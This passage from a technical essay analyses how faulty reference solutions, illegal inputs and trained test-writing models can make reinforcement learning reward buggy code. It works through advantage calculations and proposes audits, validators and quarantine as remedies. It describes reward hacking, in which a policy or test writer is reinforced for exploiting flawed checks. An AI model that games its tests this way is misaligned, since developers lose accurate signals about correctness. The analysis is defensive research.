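Rounding can have the same effect. On many systems, the standard C++ output functions print 0.125 to two decimals as 0.12, because they round an exact half to the even digit. A program that adds half a hundredth and rounds down gives 0.13. If the problem statement allows a small error, both answers are right, but a text comparison accepts only the one that matches the reference. A small negative result may also appear as −0.00 in one program and 0.00 in another.

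A slow reference solution can keep large inputs out of the test set, even if its answers are correct. Suppose an accepted program takes 1.8 seconds on the largest inputs, under a two-second limit. In a sandbox that is 20% slower than the judge, it takes 2.16 seconds and times out. A pipeline that drops every input on which the reference times out, as Klear-CodeTest does, loses all the largest inputs. Correct programs still earn their rewards, but so do programs that the judge would reject as too slow.

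### How a quirk earns reward

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the problem about stretches. Three are correct, one starts its best sum at 0, and four are wrong in more obvious ways. If the tests contain no all-negative list, the three correct programs pass, and so does the one that starts at 0.

The pipeline then adds −5, −2, −9 with the wrong answer 0. Now only the program that starts at 0 passes. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331, which gives these advantages:

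- The passing program gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65.
- Each of the other seven gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38.

Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.

The same eight programs would get these advantages under three versions of the tests:

| Programs | No all-negative list | −5, −2, −9 with the answer 0 | −5, −2, −9 with the answer −2 |
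|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | +1.00 | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| One that starts at 0 | +1.00 | +2.65 | −0.77 |
| Four wrong in other ways | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.77 |

Including a test with the wrong answer is worse than leaving the test out. The algorithm treats a correct program exactly like one that fails every test, and it pushes the policy towards the bug more than twice as hard as it pushed towards each passing program before.

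Training continues to reinforce the bug as it spreads. If k of the eight programs share it, their advantages add up to √(k(8 − k)), which is 2.65 when one program has the bug and peaks at 4 when four do. Once all eight share it, every reward is 1, so the problem looks solved on a chart of the average reward, but all the advantages are zero and training on this problem stops.

The policy never sees the reference's code, so it can't copy a quirk directly. Training can only reinforce quirks that the policy already produces occasionally, and these are mostly mistakes that are also common in human code. A strange bug in one contestant's program therefore matters little, but a common habit, such as starting a maximum at 0 or using floating-point square roots, can recur in the references for many problems, so that training reinforces it repeatedly.

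A reference solution that makes an arbitrary choice does less damage to the policy's correctness than one that is wrong. If all eight programs are correct and five of them break ties as the reference does, those five get an advantage of +0.77 and the other three get −1.29. The policy learns a convention that the real judge would accept but doesn't require. The update teaches it nothing useful, and it may write fewer kinds of solution afterwards.

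### When no sample shares the quirk

If the reference's bug is so unusual that none of the eight programs has it, all eight fail, including the correct ones. Their rewards are equal, so training on them doesn't change the policy. The only loss is the problem and the computing time.

That time can be considerable. The *CodeHacker* experiment used eight programs per problem and allowed up to 24,000 tokens (word fragments) for each, so a wasted group could use up to 192,000 tokens. DAPO, the algorithm used there, discards groups in which all the rewards are equal and draws more problems to replace them. This keeps the update the same size, but the policy has to write more programs.

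Whether a quirk is harmless in this way depends on how often the policy writes it:

| Share of the policy's programs with the quirk | Chance that a group of eight contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |

The chance of sampling a program that reproduces the reference's bug grows if the same problem comes up repeatedly. If 1% of sampled programs do so, the chance of at least one in 20 groups of eight is about 80%. When one appears and the other seven programs in its group fail, it gets the full advantage of +2.65. Larger groups are more likely to contain a correct solution to a hard problem, but also more likely to contain a program that reproduces a rare bug in the reference.

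### Training a model to write the tests

Developers can also train the model that writes the tests, for example by rewarding it whenever the policy's program and the reference print different outputs. A disagreement can mean that the program is wrong, but it can also mean that the reference is wrong, that the input is illegal, or that both outputs are right and the comparison is too strict.

As the policy learns, its bugs become harder to find, but the reference doesn't improve. Suppose 5% of the test writer's inputs expose a bug in the policy's program, 1% expose a bug in the reference, and 4% are illegal inputs on which the two programs differ. Half of the writer's rewards then come from bugs in the policy's program. If training removes nine-tenths of those bugs, the 5% drops to 0.5%, and only one reward in 11 comes from a bug in the policy's program. The other ten train the writer to look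 for illegal inputs and bugs in the reference.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. An ordinary generator produces illegal inputs by accident at a roughly steady rate, but a model that is rewarded for an illegal input during training becomes more likely to write others like it.

#### One model as solver and test writer

Xu and colleagues train a single model in both roles. As the test writer, it receives a problem and a candidate program and writes one test. The model writes the expected output itself instead of taking it from a reference solution, but a reference solution is still used to decide whether the test counts.

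In the first stage, the model earns a reward of 1 if the reference solution prints the output the model wrote for its test and the test is not copied from an example in the problem statement. The second stage begins once about 75% of the model's tests agree with the reference. To earn the reward then, the test must also make a program that has failed at least one of the dataset's tests print a different output.

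The model has to predict the reference's output, so many illegal inputs get no reward because the reference crashes or prints something unpredictable. An illegal input can still be rewarded if its result is predictable. For example, if the problem statement promises at least one number, the reference may print 0 for an empty list while the candidate program crashes. The published rewards include no validator, and the paper's theoretical analysis assumes that all inputs are legal.

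A bug in the reference solution trains the model towards the wrong answer. Suppose the reference returns 0 for −5, −2, −9, when the right answer is −2. The model earns nothing for writing −2, and the first stage rewards it for writing 0. The second stage also rewards 0 if the candidate program handles negative numbers correctly and is wrong for some other reason.

Xu and colleagues measure the soundness of the tests by how often the reference disagrees with them, so an error in the reference would not appear in their measure. They also use the tests to choose between finished programs, picking the one that passes the most. Their analysis shows that more tests make this choice more reliable if the tests are good enough. If the reference is faulty, adding tests that reproduce its fault would make a program with the same fault more likely to be chosen.

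The solver's reward comes only from the dataset's tests, so a bad test from the writer can't directly reward a bad program. Bad tests could still do harm indirectly, because the same model plays both roles and what it learns as a test writer may affect the programs it writes. The reference solution also had to pass the dataset's tests, but those tests can't reveal a mistake they share with the reference.

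#### Other ways to reward the writer

Other systems do use the generated tests to reward the policy. *RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, in which one model learns to write tests that catch a second model's bugs, while the second learns to pass those tests. *ATGen* (2025) also uses a trained test generator to reward a model that writes code. If the test writer in such a system learned to exploit a bug in the reference solution, the policy could earn reward by reproducing that bug.

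*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) doesn't need a reference program. For each task, one model writes several solutions and several tests. The task's trusted tests determine which solutions count as correct. If a new test fails even one correct solution, its reward is negative, and becomes more negative with each incorrect solution that passes. The correct solutions act like several references, because a test can't earn a positive reward if they behave differently on its input.

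The rule still has a gap, at least as the paper states it. A test that every program fails lets no incorrect solution through, so its penalty is zero. An illegal input that crashes every program would therefore receive neither credit nor a penalty.

The trusted tests can also contain errors, which then determine which programs count as "correct". *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out that training without a reference implementation may still use reference supervision.

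Rewarding only agreement with correct programs would create a different problem, because the writer could produce trivial tests that almost every program passes, as *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* points out. Xu and colleagues ask for one test at a time to avoid a related problem. A model asked for several tests at once could write many easy ones if it were rewarded for the number of correct tests, or a few safe ones if it were rewarded for accuracy.

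#### What validators and extra references can do

A validator removes the reward for illegal inputs, as long as it checks every constraint. A missing check matters more when the model writing the inputs is being trained. A fixed generator may seldom produce an illegal input that the validator misses, but a model rewarded for one during training will learn to produce more. Developers therefore need to try to break the validator before training, as *CodeHacker* does, and keep examining rewarded inputs during the run.

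With a second reference, the writer earns a reward only if both references give equivalent outputs and the policy's program differs from them. This removes the reward for bugs that only one reference has, and most rewards for arbitrary choices if the references choose differently. Bugs that the references share still earn rewards. How often those bugs appear on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of how often a trained writer will find them, because training favours whatever inputs earn rewards.

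Inputs on which the references disagree should earn the writer nothing, but developers should save them for examination.

### What the experiments can show

Faulty references, illegal inputs and wrong expected outputs are all documented. The advantages in the table follow from the formula, so we know what the algorithm does when such a test is used to score such a group of programs. The table does not show how often this happens in a real training run, or whether the resulting habit carries over to new problems.

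These questions can't be answered from benchmark scores. In the *CodeHacker* experiment, the untrained model solved 43 of 68 medium problems at the first attempt. It solved 40 after training on CodeContests+ and 45 after training on the version with the attack inputs. We would expect this if the weaker tests had rewarded bugs. But a drop of three problems can easily be luck, and the added inputs mainly catch wrong programs that used to pass, whether or not any reference solution shared their bugs.

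Xu and colleagues' results are some evidence against large-scale exploitation by the test writer. Their trained 7B model solved 37.0% of LiveCodeBench problems in a single attempt, and 48.8% when it wrote 32 programs and used its own tests to pick one. Tests that consisted mostly of illegal inputs or copied bugs could hardly have helped that much on an independent benchmark, but a small share of such tests would not have prevented the gain.

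They also tried the second-stage reward from the start. Their 1.5B model received almost no reward for a long time, so any shortcuts can't have been easy to find. A stronger model might find them sooner. The paper's remarks about reward hacking explain the reward design and don't describe a case that occurred during training.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether a policy learns bugs from faulty references. Researchers could take a few hundred problems with reliable references, plant the same common bug in half of the references, and train one policy with the altered answers and another with the correct ones. They would then count how often each policy writes the bug on new problems whose official tests expose it. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would show whether the difference is larger than the usual variation between runs.

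### Signs during a training run

The clearest warning is a reward that rises while the original judge's acceptance rate barely changes. Suppose the tests pass 30% of the policy's programs at the start and the judge accepts 27%. Later the tests pass 45% and the judge accepts 28%. If every program that the judge accepts also passes the tests, the tests' precision has dropped from 90% to 62%.

A reward curve alone would not show this. *ATGen* presents the higher reward of a policy trained with its generator as proof that the generator is a better source of reward, but the tests also affect the reward, as they do in HardTestGen's reward curve. Grading both policies with the same independent tests would show whether the generator is the better source.

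A few hundred verdicts are enough for this check. With 200 passing programs from each of two checkpoints, a drop in precision from 90% to 80% is nearly three times the standard error. For regular checks, engineers are better off getting the verdicts from an archive of official tests, like the one He and colleagues used for AtCoder, or through an agreement with a contest site. The ethics statement in *CodeHacker* rejects using public judges to evaluate AI agents automatically, because this burdens a service meant for human contestants.

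The engineer can get a more specific sign by running a second reference solution on the stored inputs and looking for outputs that differ from the expected ones. On the input −5, −2, −9, one reference prints 0 and the other prints −2. If someone establishes that −2 is right, the engineer can measure what share of the policy's programs print 0 at each checkpoint. A rise from 10% to 40% would show that the policy is learning the bug, even if its benchmark scores barely move. The same measurement on problems outside the training set would show whether the bug has spread to them.

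Problems on which most accepted human programs fail are also suspect, but this sign is missing when most humans share the bug. In that case, the policy's correct programs may reveal it. In the example, three of the eight programs fail only one test, and all three print the same answer on that test. This doesn't prove them right, but it is a good reason to look at the test. A list of three numbers has only six stretches, so a person can check in a few seconds that the largest sum is −2.

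### Remedies

One remedy is to take the expected outputs from a different accepted program each time a problem comes up. Suppose one of four references wrongly starts its best sum at 0, and the policy writes the same mix of eight programs each time. Over four rounds, a correct program gets an average advantage of +0.87, higher than the +0.08 for the program with the same bug. If the buggy reference were used every time, the advantages would be −0.38 and +2.65.

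Rotating the reference solution works only if the faulty references are a minority and the same problem comes up several times. If it comes up once, whether the reference is correct depends on chance. Arbitrary choices and formatting habits need a checker that accepts any valid output, because rotation would reward a different convention each time.

A simpler option is quarantine, where the software removes from the tests any input on which the references disagree and stores it with all the outputs. In the example, the correct programs and the one with the bug then all get an advantage of +1.00, so training no longer favours the bug but doesn't discourage it either. The input should return to the tests as soon as someone has found the right answer, because the correct programs then get +1.29 and the one with the bug gets −0.77. For small inputs, a brute-force program can often determine the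 right answer. When references disagree on many inputs for one problem, the cause is more likely to be a missing checker or an incomplete validator than many separate bugs.

A reference may be too slow to finish a large legal input within the time limit. If another accepted program finishes in time, the input is fair, and the slower references can run without a limit to confirm the answer. This keeps the largest inputs in the tests without relying on a single program for their answers. The policy's programs must still meet the original limit.

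Engineers should also audit programs that pass. A good place to start is the lone passing program in a group, because it gets the largest advantage and is often wrong on hard problems. Auditors can test it against outputs from another reference solution, compare it with a brute-force program on small inputs, and read the code if the results differ. They should run the same checks on a random sample of all passing programs, because auditing only lone passes would make the tests look worse than they are.

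If an audit finds a program that passed because it shared a reference solution's bug, the engineer should correct the expected output, search the other references for the same bug, and recalculate the outputs of any that have it. The engineer should also check how often the current policy writes the same bug. If it has become common, training may have to resume from a checkpoint saved before the bug began to spread.
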